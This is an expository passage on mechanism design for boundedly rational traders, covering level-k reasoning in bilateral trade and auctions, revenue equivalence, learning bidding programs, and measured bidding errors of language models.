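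Plurality voting passes too, except in very small elections. Whichever candidate a voter votes for, her favourite might win and so might her least favourite. But if a poll shows her favourite far behind two close rivals, she can easily see that she should vote for the rival she prefers. Avoiding obvious manipulations therefore protects a rule only while participants know little about one another. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) points out that the definition assumes they do know little.

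Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li study strategically simple mechanisms, in which each participant can find a best strategy from her beliefs about the others' preferences, assuming only that nobody will use a dominated strategy. She doesn't need to consider what the others believe about her.

Li describes a committee whose chair chooses two options for a vote while the members submit rankings of all the options. The option that more members prefer wins. Ranking honestly is a dominant strategy for the members, so the chair only has to estimate their preferences. Suppose her utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0. If she thinks A has a 30% chance of beating B and an 80% chance of beating C, she expects 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 from a vote between A and B and 0.8 from a vote between A and C, so she picks A and C. Three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, which is consistent with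 the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because the chair has no dominant strategy.

The drawback of strategically simple mechanisms is that they divide power unevenly. Börgers and Li proved that, under mild conditions, they are "local dictatorships", meaning that for any given set of preferences, only one person's choice affects the outcome once everyone discards dominated actions. In bilateral trade, for instance, one side names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. The outcome also depends on the chair's beliefs, which may be wrong.

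A different problem arises when the designer can't finish the calculation. Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms charge each participant for the loss she causes the others. Nisan and Ronen (2011) proved in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that in auctions of many objects, nearly every reasonable shortcut for computing the allocation makes honesty no longer a dominant strategy.

Suppose Rosa values an eastern plot of land at $6,000, Sam values the western plot at $6,000, and Tom values the two together at $7,000. A quick algorithm accepts the highest bid first, so if everyone is honest, Tom gets both plots. If Rosa claims a value of $8,000, she gets the eastern plot and Sam gets the western one. She pays the $1,000 that the others lose because of her, since they would have had $7,000 of value without her and now have $6,000. Her lie gains her $5,000 and raises the total value from $7,000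 to $12,000.

Nisan and Ronen's remedy lets Rosa get the better allocation without lying. She reports $6,000 and adds an appeal, asking the designer to run the algorithm again as if she had reported $8,000. The designer compares the two allocations using the values people actually reported and chooses the better one. Rosa still pays $1,000 and gains $5,000.

Honesty with a suitable appeal is then feasibly dominant, meaning that Rosa knows of nothing better. More exactly, let b(x) be the best reply she has found to the others' actions x, for those x that she has analysed. An action a is feasibly dominant if

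u(a, x) ≥ u(b(x), x) for every x that she has analysed.

The guarantee holds if what she has worked out depends only on the others' reported values and not on their appeals. It is weaker than ordinary dominance because a better action may exist that she hasn't found. The designer also has to rerun the algorithm for each appeal, and if nobody finds an improvement, the algorithm's original allocation stands, even if it is poor.

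Some designers may not want participants to understand their own incentives. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* examines designers who choose a more complicated mechanism and so can no longer predict how people will play. As Li describes the argument, such a designer might still profit from participants' confusion, so a seller's interests can conflict with bidders' need for simplicity.

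## Incentive compatibility and bilateral trade: Myerson-Satterthwaite for bounded agents

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove in two steps that a buyer and a seller with private values can't always trade when the buyer values the good more. First, they use the revelation principle to consider only mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. They then show that the payments needed to keep both traders honest exceed the gains from efficient trade. Both steps can fail when the traders' reasoning is bounded.

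Erika's piano is worth x to her and y to Peter, with both values uniform between $0 and $1,000. Peter is tempted to understate his value. To keep him honest, the rules must raise his expected gain by $1 times his probability of trading for each extra dollar the piano is worth to him. Averaged over his possible values, this costs as much as giving him $1,000 − y in every trade. Keeping Erika honest costs as much as giving her x in every trade. Together they need $1,000 − (y − x) per trade, but each trade creates a gain of only y − x. The budget therefore balances only if y − x averages at least $500 over the trades they make.

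If they trade whenever y is above x, the average gap between y and x among trades is only $333. To raise it to $500, the rules must exclude every trade in which y exceeds x by less than $250. The double auction excludes exactly these trades in the equilibrium from the first section, so no mechanism can improve on its average gain of $141.

### Effort and the revelation principle

Halpern and Pass point out that the revelation principle fails when computation is costly.

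Suppose a shop takes $10 off the bill of any customer who solves a puzzle. Ann finds the effort worthwhile for any discount above $4, but Ben only for one above $15, so only Ann gets the discount. A direct mechanism would ask customers how hard they find puzzles and give the discount to those who would have solved this one. Ben would then say that he finds puzzles easy, because the direct mechanism removes the effort that had kept him from getting the discount.

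Direct mechanisms can also require too much thought. At a fixed price of $500, Erika needs to know only whether the piano is worth more than that to her. If she had to report an exact value, she might need an appraiser. Any number on the same side of $500 as her true value would lead to the same outcome, so her best response is to name one without working out the exact value.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2004 that a designer may prefer a mechanism under which an agent can gain by lying. In their settings, the best truthful mechanism makes a concession to an agent who would otherwise gain by lying. Under the non-truthful mechanism, the agent gets the concession only by finding a profitable lie, which is NP-hard. An agent with unlimited computing power finds the lie, and the outcome is the same as under the truthful mechanism. If the agent can't find it, the designer gets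 a better outcome.

### The double auction at different levels

Level-k traders calculate without effort, but the revelation principle also fails for them because their beliefs depend on which messages are available, which economists call a menu effect. A level-1 trader thinks the other trader picks a message at random from those available. Adding or removing a message therefore changes what she expects, even if nobody would ever use that message.

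Crawford works out what level-k traders do in the double auction. Suppose Erika expects Peter's bids to be spread evenly up to some highest bid B. Her best asking price is then (2x + B)/3. If Peter expects her asks to be spread evenly from some lowest ask A upwards, his best bid is (2y + A)/3. They trade when his bid is at least as high as her ask, which means that

y − x ≥ (B − A)/2.

At level 1, Erika and Peter each expect offers anywhere from $0 to $1,000. Erika therefore holds out for high bids, but no level-1 buyer bids above $667. At level 2, she expects a level-1 buyer's bids, so B is $667, and Peter expects no ask below $333. In equilibrium, offers that can lead to a trade run from $250 to $750.

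If the buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer values the good at least g thousand dollars more than the seller does, the average gain is 1/6 − g²/2 + g³/3 thousand dollars.

| Traders | Erika's ask | Peter's bid | Smallest gap g | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at level 1 | 2x/3 + $333 | 2y/3 | 1/2 | 1/12, or $83 |
| Linear equilibrium | 2x/3 + $250 | 2y/3 + $83 | 1/4 | 9/64, or $141 |
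| Both at level 2 | 2x/3 + $222 | 2y/3 + $111 | 1/6 | 25/162, or $154 |

Crawford's 2021 draft lists the two level-k gains as 1/24 and 11/72, but the formula gives the figures in the table. The last figure in the table falls to about $153 if level-2 traders who see no chance of a profitable trade name their own values, as the draft assumes. When a level-1 trader meets a level-2 trader, the smallest gap is 1/3 and the average gain is $123.

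If the piano is worth $400 to Erika and $600 to Peter, she asks $600 at level 1 and he bids $400, so they don't trade. They don't trade in equilibrium either, as the first section showed. At level 2 she asks $489, he bids $511, and they trade at $500. Deeper reasoning doesn't help, because level-3 traders respond to the generous offers of level 2 by demanding more. For most values, two level-3 traders trade only if the piano is worth at least $278 more to the buyer than to the seller.

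Suppose Erika and Peter report their values to a broker who makes the equilibrium offers for them. A level-1 trader expects reports spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. Honest reports have this same distribution, so her best response is to report honestly. A level-2 trader expects level-1 traders to be honest, so she is honest too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. The average gain is $141 whatever the traders' levels. Replacing the auction with the broker therefore helps level-1 traders and harms level-2 traders, although the two mechanisms are equivalent under the revelation principle.

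A designer could also correct level-1 beliefs by shortening the menu of allowed offers. Suppose the auction allows no bid above $750 and no ask below $250. If level-1 traders expect random offers from these shorter menus, they make the equilibrium offers, and their average gain rises from $83 to $141. Crawford knows of no evidence that people's expectations change with the menu in this way, though he notes that similar effects are common in marketing.

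### A mechanism that makes every worthwhile trade

Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, proved that level-k traders can make every worthwhile trade without outside money. In an example adapted from that paper, Erika, the seller, values the piano at $200 or $600, and Peter, the buyer, values it at $300 or $700. All four combinations are equally likely. They should trade unless she values it at $600 and he values it at $300.

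In equilibrium, no mechanism can achieve this. When Peter's value is 3, he can't pay more than 3, and when Erika's is 6, she can't accept less than 6. Setting the price at 3 in the first case and 6 in the second gives them the least reason to lie. The designer can still choose the price p when Erika's value is 2 and Peter's is 7.

- If Peter's value is 7, honesty brings him 7 − p half the time and 7 − 6 = 1 the other half. Claiming a value of 3 brings him 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. He is honest only if 8 − p ≥ 4, so p can be at most 4.
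- If Erika's value is 2, honesty brings her p − 2 half the time and 3 − 2 = 1 the other half. Claiming a value of 6 brings her 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. She is honest only if p − 1 ≥ 4, so p must be at least 5.

Kneeland's mechanism gives each trader four messages. The table shows the price for each pair, with a dash where they don't trade.

| | Erika: blank | Erika: 2a | Erika: 2b | Erika: 6 |
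|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peter: blank** | 4.5 | 7 | 3 | – |
| **Peter: 7a** | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| **Peter: 7b** | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| **Peter: 3** | – | 3 | 3 | – |

A level-1 Peter thinks Erika is equally likely to send any of her messages. If his value is 7, sending 7a earns him an average of (5 + 2.5 + 1 + 1)/4 ≈ 2.4, more than any other message. By the same calculation, a level-1 Erika with a value of 2 sends 2a. Traders with values of 3 and 6 send "3" and "6", because every other message would lose them money on average.

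A level-2 Peter expects Erika to send 2a or 6, with equal probability. If his value is 7, his best message is 7b, and he expects to get the piano at a price of 3 when her value is 2. A level-2 Erika with a value of 2 expects Peter to send 7a or 3. Her best message is 2b, and she expects to receive a payment of 6 when his value is 7.

If these two level-2 traders meet, they trade at 4.5. Peter expected to pay 3 and Erika expected to receive 6, so both get a worse price than they expected. His expected price satisfies p ≤ 4 and hers satisfies p ≥ 5. No single price could satisfy both conditions, but the traders can expect different prices. The other combinations of levels 1 and 2 also trade exactly when they should, and nobody loses money.

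Nobody at these levels sends the blank message, but the mechanism fails without it. If the designer removes it from both menus, a level-1 Peter with a value of 7 does best by claiming a value of 3. He expects 8/3 from that claim, compared with 7.5/3 from 7b. He then misses the trade whenever Erika's value is 6.

Kneeland's general proof covers any finite, evenly spaced values that overlap suitably, and any highest level of reasoning. Each trader at level 2 or above expects to get the whole gain from trade. Peter expects to pay only what the piano is worth to Erika, and Erika expects to receive everything it is worth to Peter, so honesty is best for both, whatever the other's value. A Clarke-Groves mechanism actually gives each trader the whole gain, and an outsider covers the difference between what Peter pays and what Erika receives. Kneeland's mechanism needs no outsider, because two traders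 at the same level are both wrong about what the other will do and end up trading at the midpoint.

The same mechanism works whatever the traders believe about each other's values, and also if they believe that others are at a mixture of lower levels. Its weakness is that level-1 traders must believe a level-0 trader is as likely to send a blank message as any other, and someone who sees no reason to send one may doubt that others would.

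### A fixed price when levels are hidden

Crawford considers a more restricted problem, in which traders report only their values and the designer wants honesty to be their best response. If the designer knows the traders' levels, she can tailor the rules to their mistakes, which Crawford calls "tacit exploitation of predictably incorrect beliefs". He computes the best mechanisms for level-1 traders whose values are not uniform. With one partial exception, these mechanisms allow more trades than in equilibrium when sellers underestimate how often buyers have high values, and fewer when sellers overestimate how often they do. In two extreme cases, the best mechanism makes the traders exchange some objects that the seller values more than the buyer does.

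If the designer can't observe traders' levels, honest reporting must be best for traders at every level. Level-1 traders always expect uniformly distributed reports. Level-2 traders expect level-1 traders to report honestly, so their beliefs are correct. Unless values are uniformly distributed, the two levels have different beliefs, and payments that make honesty best for one level generally don't make it best for the other.

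A fixed price avoids this difficulty because it makes honesty a dominant strategy. Crawford proved that, apart from special cases, a single fixed price is the best mechanism when levels are hidden. For values close to uniform, the average gain is only about $16 less than under the best mechanism in equilibrium. The designer needs to know how values are distributed to choose the best price. Crawford cites a procedure by Jernej Čopič and Clara Ponsatí that works without this knowledge, in which a mediator takes offers continuously and reveals them only when they become compatible.

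For the piano, letting Erika make a take-it-or-leave-it offer produces the same average gain as a fixed price of $500, if she realises that Peter will accept any price below his value. But if she is a level-1 reasoner who thinks he accepts at random, she would ask for as much as the rules allow. A fixed price avoids this problem because she doesn't have to predict his response.

### When the impossibility survives

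Kneeland's result seems to contradict a 2019 paper by Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano, who found that level-k traders can't always trade efficiently. Rubbini traces the disagreement to the designer's goal. A social choice function specifies everything about the outcome for each pair of values, including the price, whereas a social choice set contains several such functions, any of which the designer accepts. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano studied functions, while Kneeland's designer accepts any function that gives efficient trade, whatever the price.

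Rubbini's theorem uses a condition called weak solution consistency. A solution of a mechanism is any combination of strategies that the analyst's theory of behaviour allows. The condition requires that, for every type of every participant, there is at least one solution in which a participant of that type wouldn't gain by acting like another type. The solution may differ from type to type.

Suppose that a mechanism produces the same function f in every solution. For a participant of type t, take the solution in which she wouldn't gain by imitating type t′. The outcome there is f, so

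E[u(f(t, s))] ≥ E[u(f(t′, s))],

where u is her utility and s is the other participant's type. The solution may be different for another type, but its outcome is still f. Therefore f is Bayesian incentive compatible for everyone, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite calculation rules out efficient trade.

The argument fails for a social choice set because different solutions can produce different social choice functions, so Peter's incentive to be honest can come from one function and Erika's from another. In Kneeland's example, when Peter's value is 7 and Erika's is 2, the price is 3 in his function and 6 in hers.

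Weak solution consistency holds in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and in level-k models where some traders may be at level 2 or above. It can fail if all traders are at level 1. A level-1 Peter with a value of $500 bids $333 in the double auction, and since a level-1 Erika never asks for less, he almost never buys. If he imitated a buyer with a value of $750, he would bid $500 and buy the piano for between $417 and $500 whenever Erika's value was at most $250. The outcome therefore isn't incentive compatible, but Peter doesn't notice because he expects random asks. A level-2 buyer would respond to what level-1 sellers actually do, so the auction would no longer produce a single function from values to outcomes.

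Another possible exception is cursed equilibrium, a theory by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others privately know. Rubbini shows that the condition can fail when one person's payoff depends on what another knows, as when the seller of a used car knows its faults. The condition still holds when people know their own values, as Erika and Peter do, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem in its original setting also applies to cursed traders.

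Some goals remain impossible even when the designer accepts a set of functions. For instance, no auction can charge every winner her full value unless it excludes bidders with lower values. If it didn't exclude them, every function in the set would give bidders a reason to understate their values, so the designer couldn't motivate different bidders with different functions.

### Relying on mistaken beliefs

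Kneeland's designer doesn't have to lie. She can publish the price table, and everyone who trades gains or breaks even. But she benefits from the traders' ignorance of what others do, so she has a reason to keep records of past trades secret. Crawford also has to assume that traders never ask whether the mechanism could deliver what both expect. If Erika and Peter compared expectations before trading, they would see that it couldn't deliver both.

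The benefit will probably disappear once traders gain some experience. Suppose a level-2 Peter with a value of 7 learns that sellers with a value of 2 usually send 2b. If he sends 7b, he expects (2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75. If he claims a value of 3, he expects 4/2 = 2, so he starts to lie and misses the trade when Erika's value is 6. Level-2 traders in the double auction would likewise learn to make less generous offers.

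Crawford accepts that people who have played enough similar games will have learned to play an equilibrium. He studies level-k traders because some mechanisms have to work the first time, and others are too complex for people to learn. Most people sell only a few houses in their lives, for example, but the agents who advise them may handle hundreds of sales. A mechanism that depends on traders' mistakes is therefore a poor choice for a market with experienced advisers. A fixed price doesn't have this problem, since honesty is best at any level of experience.

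Whether the exploitation is acceptable also depends on what the traders get. In Kneeland's example, two level-2 traders with values of 2 and 7 each gain 2.5 compared with not trading. The extreme mechanisms in Crawford's computations are harder to defend, because they hold traders to exchanges that at least one of them regrets.

### What people do when they bargain

Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter tested the double auction in a 1989 laboratory study. People's offers rose roughly in line with their values, much as in the linear equilibrium, but this doesn't show that they reasoned their way to it. If three-quarters of sellers were at level 2 and the rest at level 1, the average ask for the piano would also be 2x/3 + $250, so only individual offers could distinguish the two explanations.

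Pairs who bargained face to face in Radner and Schotter's experiment captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, more than the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem allows in equilibrium. In 2002, Kathleen Valley, Leigh Thompson, Robert Gibbons and Max Bazerman reported a similar result for pairs who could communicate before a double auction. Many of these pairs agreed on a single price, which both then submitted.

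Conversation alone can't explain this, because the theorem covers every mechanism, including those that let traders talk first. At least one of its assumptions about behaviour must have failed, most likely the assumption that traders conceal their values whenever doing so benefits them. To agree on a price that suits both, a pair must learn something about each other's values, and people may reveal more in conversation than is in their interest. Crawford cites work by Saran on mechanisms for populations in which some traders are honest regardless of their incentives. The experiments suggest that when people can talk, such traders matter at least as much as limited reasoning.

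### How much the impossibility costs

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that when traders do play an equilibrium and their values are independent, the best mechanism always captures at least half of the gains from efficient trade. They also constructed cases in which the share comes arbitrarily close to one half, so no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier results had placed the guarantee between 0.317 and 0.736.

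In those cases, the seller has the lowest possible value with positive probability, and the buyer has the highest possible value with positive probability. When these two types meet, their trade leaves a surplus in the budget. The best mechanism uses this surplus to pay for trades that involve one of the two types, but the surplus doesn't cover the remaining trades. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to a broad class of markets with many traders and goods.

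Simpler mechanisms guarantee less, as the table shows.

| Mechanism | Guaranteed share of the possible gains | Share in the piano example |
|---|---|---|
| Best mechanism | 50% | 84% |
| A coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | Between 36.8% and 43.7%; the exact figure is unknown | 75% |
| Best fixed price | None | 75% |

A fixed price cannot guarantee any minimum share of the gains from trade, because the gains may be spread across many separate price ranges. Suppose a tenth of the gains comes from objects that both traders value between $0 and $10, another tenth from objects they value between $10 and $20, and so on. Any single price falls in only one of these ranges and captures about a tenth of the gains. With a hundred ranges, it would capture about a hundredth. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) proves that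 no mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy can guarantee any fixed share of the gains, even if it chooses outcomes at random and charges the buyer more than it pays the seller.

The losses look smaller as a share of total value, which includes what the object is worth to a seller who keeps it. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) showed in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets* that the best mechanism always preserves at least 88.8% of the total value under efficient trade. According to Babaioff and colleagues, the best fixed price always preserves at least 73.8%. For the piano, the best mechanism preserves 96% and the best fixed price preserves 94%.

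A designer who can't observe traders' levels of reasoning takes a risk by choosing a fixed price. The traders' mistaken beliefs don't affect the outcome, and the fixed price loses little when values are close to uniformly distributed, but with other distributions it may lose almost all the gains from trade.

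## Revenue equivalence with bounded bidders

Revenue equivalence means that a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, and a second-price auction bring the seller the same average revenue if the bidder with the highest value wins both. The proof takes three lines. Suppose Nadia's value is v, and that if she bid like someone whose value is t, she would win with probability q(t) and pay x(t) on average.

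1. Her best expected gain is U(v) = maxₜ [v · q(t) − x(t)], and in equilibrium she gets it by bidding as her own type, with t = v.
2. If the object is worth a dollar more to her, her best gain rises by her chance of winning, so U′(v) = q(v).
3. Her average payment is therefore x(v) = v · q(v) − U(0) − ∫₀ᵛ q(s) ds, which depends only on who wins and on what the lowest type gains.

The proof needs correct beliefs about rivals' bids because it uses q for both Nadia's expected chance of winning and her actual chance. She chooses her bid using the expected chance, while the seller's revenue depends on the actual one. If she misjudges her rivals, the two chances differ and the third line no longer gives her payment.

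### Two bidders at level 1

Suppose two bidders have values between $0 and $100. Let v be a bidder's value as a fraction of $100, and let F(v) be the chance that a value is below v. A level-1 bidder thinks her rival is equally likely to bid any amount in this range. In a first-price auction, she therefore chooses her bid b to maximise (v − b) · b and bids v/2, however values are actually distributed. If F(v) = v^γ, the equilibrium bid is γv/(γ + 1), which equals v/2 only when values are uniform (γ = 1).

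The table shows average revenue without a minimum price.

| Distribution of values | Second-price, honest bids | First-price, equilibrium | First-price, both at level 1 | First-price, both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $33.3 | $33.3 | $33.3 | $33.3 |
| F(v) = v² (high values more common) | $53.3 | $53.3 | $40.0 | $46.8 |
| F(v) = √v (low values more common) | $16.7 | $16.7 | $25.0 | $16.7 |

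Level-1 bidders misjudge how much a higher bid helps. Nadia thinks a 10% higher bid raises her chance of winning by 10%. If her rival also bids half his value, the true increase is 21% when F(v) = v², so she bids too little, and only 5% when F(v) = √v, so she bids too much. A level-2 bidder expects her rival to bid half his value, so her best reply is the equilibrium bid, except that she never needs to bid above $50. This limit matters only in the middle row.

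Second-price revenue doesn't change with the bidders' levels, because bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. In a first-price auction, differences in the bidders' levels also affect who wins. If F(v) = v², a level-2 bidder with a value of $60 bids $40 and beats a level-1 bidder with a value of $75, who bids $37.50.

These figures assume that level-0 bidders bid at random. If they bid their own values instead, level-1 bidders in all three rows bid exactly as in equilibrium, and the two formats again raise the same revenue.

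### Does level-k thinking explain overbidding?

People in first-price auction experiments usually bid more than the equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, tested whether a level-k model could explain this. Most experiments used uniformly distributed values. The model predicts equilibrium bids in that case, so it can't explain the overbidding. They therefore used a 2002 experiment by Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey, in which two bidders had unevenly spaced values such as 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12.

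They estimated from each person's first five bids that 65% of people were level-1 bidders who expected random bids, 14% were level-1 bidders who expected honest bids, and 16% played equilibrium. The model fitted better than quantal response equilibrium, in which people make random errors that become rarer as they become more costly. But the evidence is thin, because a level-1 bidder who expects random bids differs from an equilibrium bidder only when her value is 12.

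Other explanations for overbidding, such as risk aversion or enjoyment of winning, apply to uniform values too. They also break revenue equivalence, but they don't involve limited reasoning. Crawford and Iriberri cite an experiment in which people faced lotteries with the same incentives as a first-price auction and still overbid, though by less, so mistaken beliefs about rivals can't be the whole explanation.

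A level-k model predicts larger errors when bidders don't know what the object is worth. Suppose each of two bidders privately sees a number between 1 and 4, with all values equally likely, and the object is worth the sum of the two numbers in dollars. In equilibrium, a bidder who sees x bids 2x in a second-price auction and x + 1 in a first-price auction, and both formats earn the seller $4 on average. A level-1 bidder thinks her rival bids at random, so she infers nothing about his number from winning. She estimates the object's worth at x + 2.5 and bids that amount in a second-price auction, which raises average revenue to $4.50. The winner suffers the winner's curse and loses money whenever both numbers are below 2.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

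In a first-price auction, she bids (x + 4.5)/2 and revenue falls to $3.75. The second-price format therefore protects revenue from mistaken beliefs only when bidders know their own values. Crawford and Iriberri's model fitted better than cursed equilibrium in two of three data sets from similar auctions. However, they cite another experiment in which the winner's curse persisted when people faced a computer instead of rivals, which suggests that some people find the inference hard.

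### Minimum prices that change beliefs

With uniform values, revenue equivalence holds for level-1 bidders unless the seller sets a minimum price. In *Behaviorally Optimal Auction Design*, Crawford, Kugler and colleagues (2009) assume that a level-1 bidder who sees a minimum price r expects random bids between r and $100, and so bids halfway between r and her value. The minimum price then raises her bid as well as excluding bidders with low values. If she instead still expects random bids from $0 upwards, she bids r or half her value, whichever is higher.

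The table compares these two possibilities. Each entry gives the highest average revenue that a minimum price can achieve, with that price in brackets.

| Distribution of values | Second-price, any level from 1 up | First-price, level 1, beliefs shift with the minimum | First-price, level 1, beliefs don't shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $41.7 ($50) | $48.2 ($44.7) | $38.5 ($57.7) |
| F(v) = v² | $58.5 ($57.7) | $63.1 ($57.7) | $53.5 ($66.9) |
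| F(v) = √v | $26.5 ($44.4) | $33.3 ($33.3) | $25.0 (any up to $50) |

The first column is also the highest revenue that any auction can earn in equilibrium. A first-price auction earns more than this in every row if beliefs shift, and less if they don't. Crawford and colleagues write that their pilot experiments favoured the assumption that beliefs shift. By their formula, the best minimum price is below the equilibrium one when γ is less than 2 and above it when γ is greater than 2, although they state the reverse in the text.

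They also give an example where equilibrium bids look implausibly low. Values start at $1, and high values are so rare that a bidder who values the object at $1,000,000 bids only $13.82 in equilibrium. A level-1 bidder with the same value bids about $500,000. If values range from $1 to $5,000, equilibrium revenue is about $2, while two level-1 bidders bring in about $7.50.

Crawford and colleagues' most extreme auction exploits level-1 beliefs. Only a bid of $100 can win. A bidder who bids $100 pays nothing if the rival bids less, but if both bid $100, a randomly chosen winner pays a huge sum M. A level-1 bidder believes her rival bids at random and has no chance of bidding exactly $100, so she bids $100 herself. With two such bidders, the seller collects M, which can be as large as the seller likes. The researchers doubt that people would behave this way, since bidders might treat $100 as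 a minimum price and expect rivals to bid it. A level-2 bidder would also refuse to take part.

### Equivalence without correct beliefs

Rubbini shows that some auctions must earn the same revenue even if bidders' expectations are wrong. Suppose that in each of two auctions, the bidders' values alone determine the winner and payments, whichever of the permitted expectations the bidders hold. Suppose also that the theory of behaviour satisfies weak solution consistency, the condition from the previous section. If the two auctions give the object to the same people, then each type's average payment can differ between them only by a constant, the difference in what the lowest type pays.

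Under these conditions, as in bilateral trade, the outcome must be incentive compatible. If q and x now stand for the actual chance of winning and the actual payment, incentive compatibility requires x′(v) = v · q′(v). Integrating this equation, which does not involve anyone's expectations, gives the same payments for any two auctions with the same q.

First-price auctions with level-k bidders don't meet the conditions, for the same reasons as the double auction. If F(v) = v² and both bidders are at level 1, Nadia bids $40 with a value of $80 and wins 64% of the time, for an average gain of $25.60. If she bid $50, as a level-1 bidder with a value of $100 does, she would always win and gain $30. The corollary applies more naturally to formats such as the second-price auction and the ascending clock, where the right bid doesn't depend on what others do.

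### Programs that learn to bid

A second-price auction can lose that protection when learning programs bid repeatedly. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two programs that shift exponentially towards bids that would have earned more in the past. If the object is worth $100 to one program's owner and $50 to the other's, the first program soon wins every auction, but the average price is only about $27 instead of $50. Once the weaker program always loses, every bid up to $50 earns it nothing, so nothing shifts its bids towards $50.

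In a first-price auction, the same programs drive the price to about $50. If the weaker program bids low, the stronger one learns to bid less, which gives the weaker one a chance to win. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if mean-based learners settle into any fixed pattern of bids, the stronger learner wins and pays roughly the weaker one's value. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends this result to auctions with minimum prices and to bidders who care about payments to different degrees.

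The two formats also give the programs' owners different incentives. In the second-price auction, an owner with a value of $40 facing a rival with a value of $50 always loses if she reports her true value to her program. If she reports $100, the program wins at an average price of about $27, and she gains about $13 per auction. In the first-price auction, owners have no reason to misreport their values to their programs.

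Low regret alone doesn't guarantee that a first-price auction gives the second-price outcome. Suppose the object is worth $100 to both bidders and their programs cycle through four pairs of equal bids: $0, $46, $64 and $73. Each program earns an average of about $27 per round, and no fixed bid would do better, so neither has ordinary regret. But the seller averages about $46 instead of nearly $100. Kolumbus and Nisan note that learners with low swap regret can't settle into such a cycle, because every correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction gives the second-price outcome.

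The first-price format also does less well when the seller offers two advertising slots, one with half as many clicks as the other. In the paper's simulations with equal values, the seller gets 31% of the total value if the owners report honestly to their programs, and 11% if they report strategically.

Zhe Feng and colleagues had earlier shown that the programs do learn to bid their true values in second-price auctions if they all first bid at random for long enough. During this random phase, the weaker program sometimes faces low rival bids, so it learns how much its own bids earn.

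Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found the opposite ranking in 2022 with Q-learning programs. Two programs with the same fixed value repeatedly chose bids from a grid of amounts, and each learned only from the bids it made. They often settled on bids well below their value in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. The best reply to a low bid in a first-price auction is only one grid step higher, which makes it easy for both programs to return to low bids after experimenting. When the auctioneer told each program the lowest bid that would have won, first-price bidding became more competitive. That information lets a program work out what its other bids would have earned, as Kolumbus and Nisan's programs can. The ranking of the two formats therefore depends on what the bidders observe.

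A seller who knows how a buyer's program learns can do better still. Mark Braverman and colleagues proved in 2018 that, against a mean-based learner, a seller can collect nearly everything the goods are worth to the buyer. In a simple version, the object is worth either $50 or $100 to the buyer in each round, with equal probability, and her program is told which. With a fixed price, the seller can't earn more than $50 per round on average.

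| Rounds | Price | Total from always buying, if worth $50 | Total from always buying, if worth $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | $0 | rises to $5,000 | rises to $10,000 |
| 101–200 | $100 | falls to $0 | stays at $10,000 |
| 201–300 | $200 | below $0 | falls to $0 |

The program buys as long as the relevant total is positive, so it buys in each of the first 200 rounds and in about half of the last 100. The seller collects about $20,000, or $67 per round, while the object is worth $75 on average. This pricing scheme would not work against a program that refuses to pay more than the object is worth. Braverman and colleagues also designed a no-regret program against which the seller can earn no more than by charging the best fixed price.

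### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues measured how far language models' bids were from the theoretical benchmark in auctions with three bidders. Each model made one bid per auction, without feedback from earlier auctions. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The figures for people are estimates from published experiments. For common-value auctions, these estimates are less comparable because they come from profits.

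| Bidder | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |

The direction of the errors matters more for revenue. In the private-value auctions, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly overbid under first-price rules and underbid under second-price rules, so a seller facing them would probably earn more from a first-price auction. People mostly overbid in both formats. In the second-price experiment behind these estimates, 67% of people's bids were above their values and 27% were equal to them, so a seller can't count on the revenue from honest bidding even when bidding honestly is a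 dominant strategy.

In the sealed-bid auctions that Zhu and colleagues ran, honest bidding would earn the seller $24.50 on average. If Gemma 3 27B's average shortfall in those auctions were the same at every value, the seller would lose more than a fifth of that revenue.

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the table, bid almost exactly as theory predicts when it knew its own value, so revenue equivalence should hold closely for bidders like it. It made much larger errors in common-value auctions, which suggests that better calculation removes simple bidding mistakes sooner than the winner's curse.

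### Finding out what the object is worth

In the models so far, bidders know their own values or receive information about them without effort. But a company bidding for a delivery contract may have to solve a difficult routing problem before it knows what the contract is worth. Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2001 that such bidders have to decide strategically how much to compute, and that some may even use computing time to estimate a rival's value.

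Suppose an object is worth either $0 or $100 to each of two bidders, independently and with equal probability, and finding out costs a bidder $15. They enter a second-price auction. A bidder who doesn't find out does best to bid $50, her average value. Whether Nadia should pay to find out depends on her rival:

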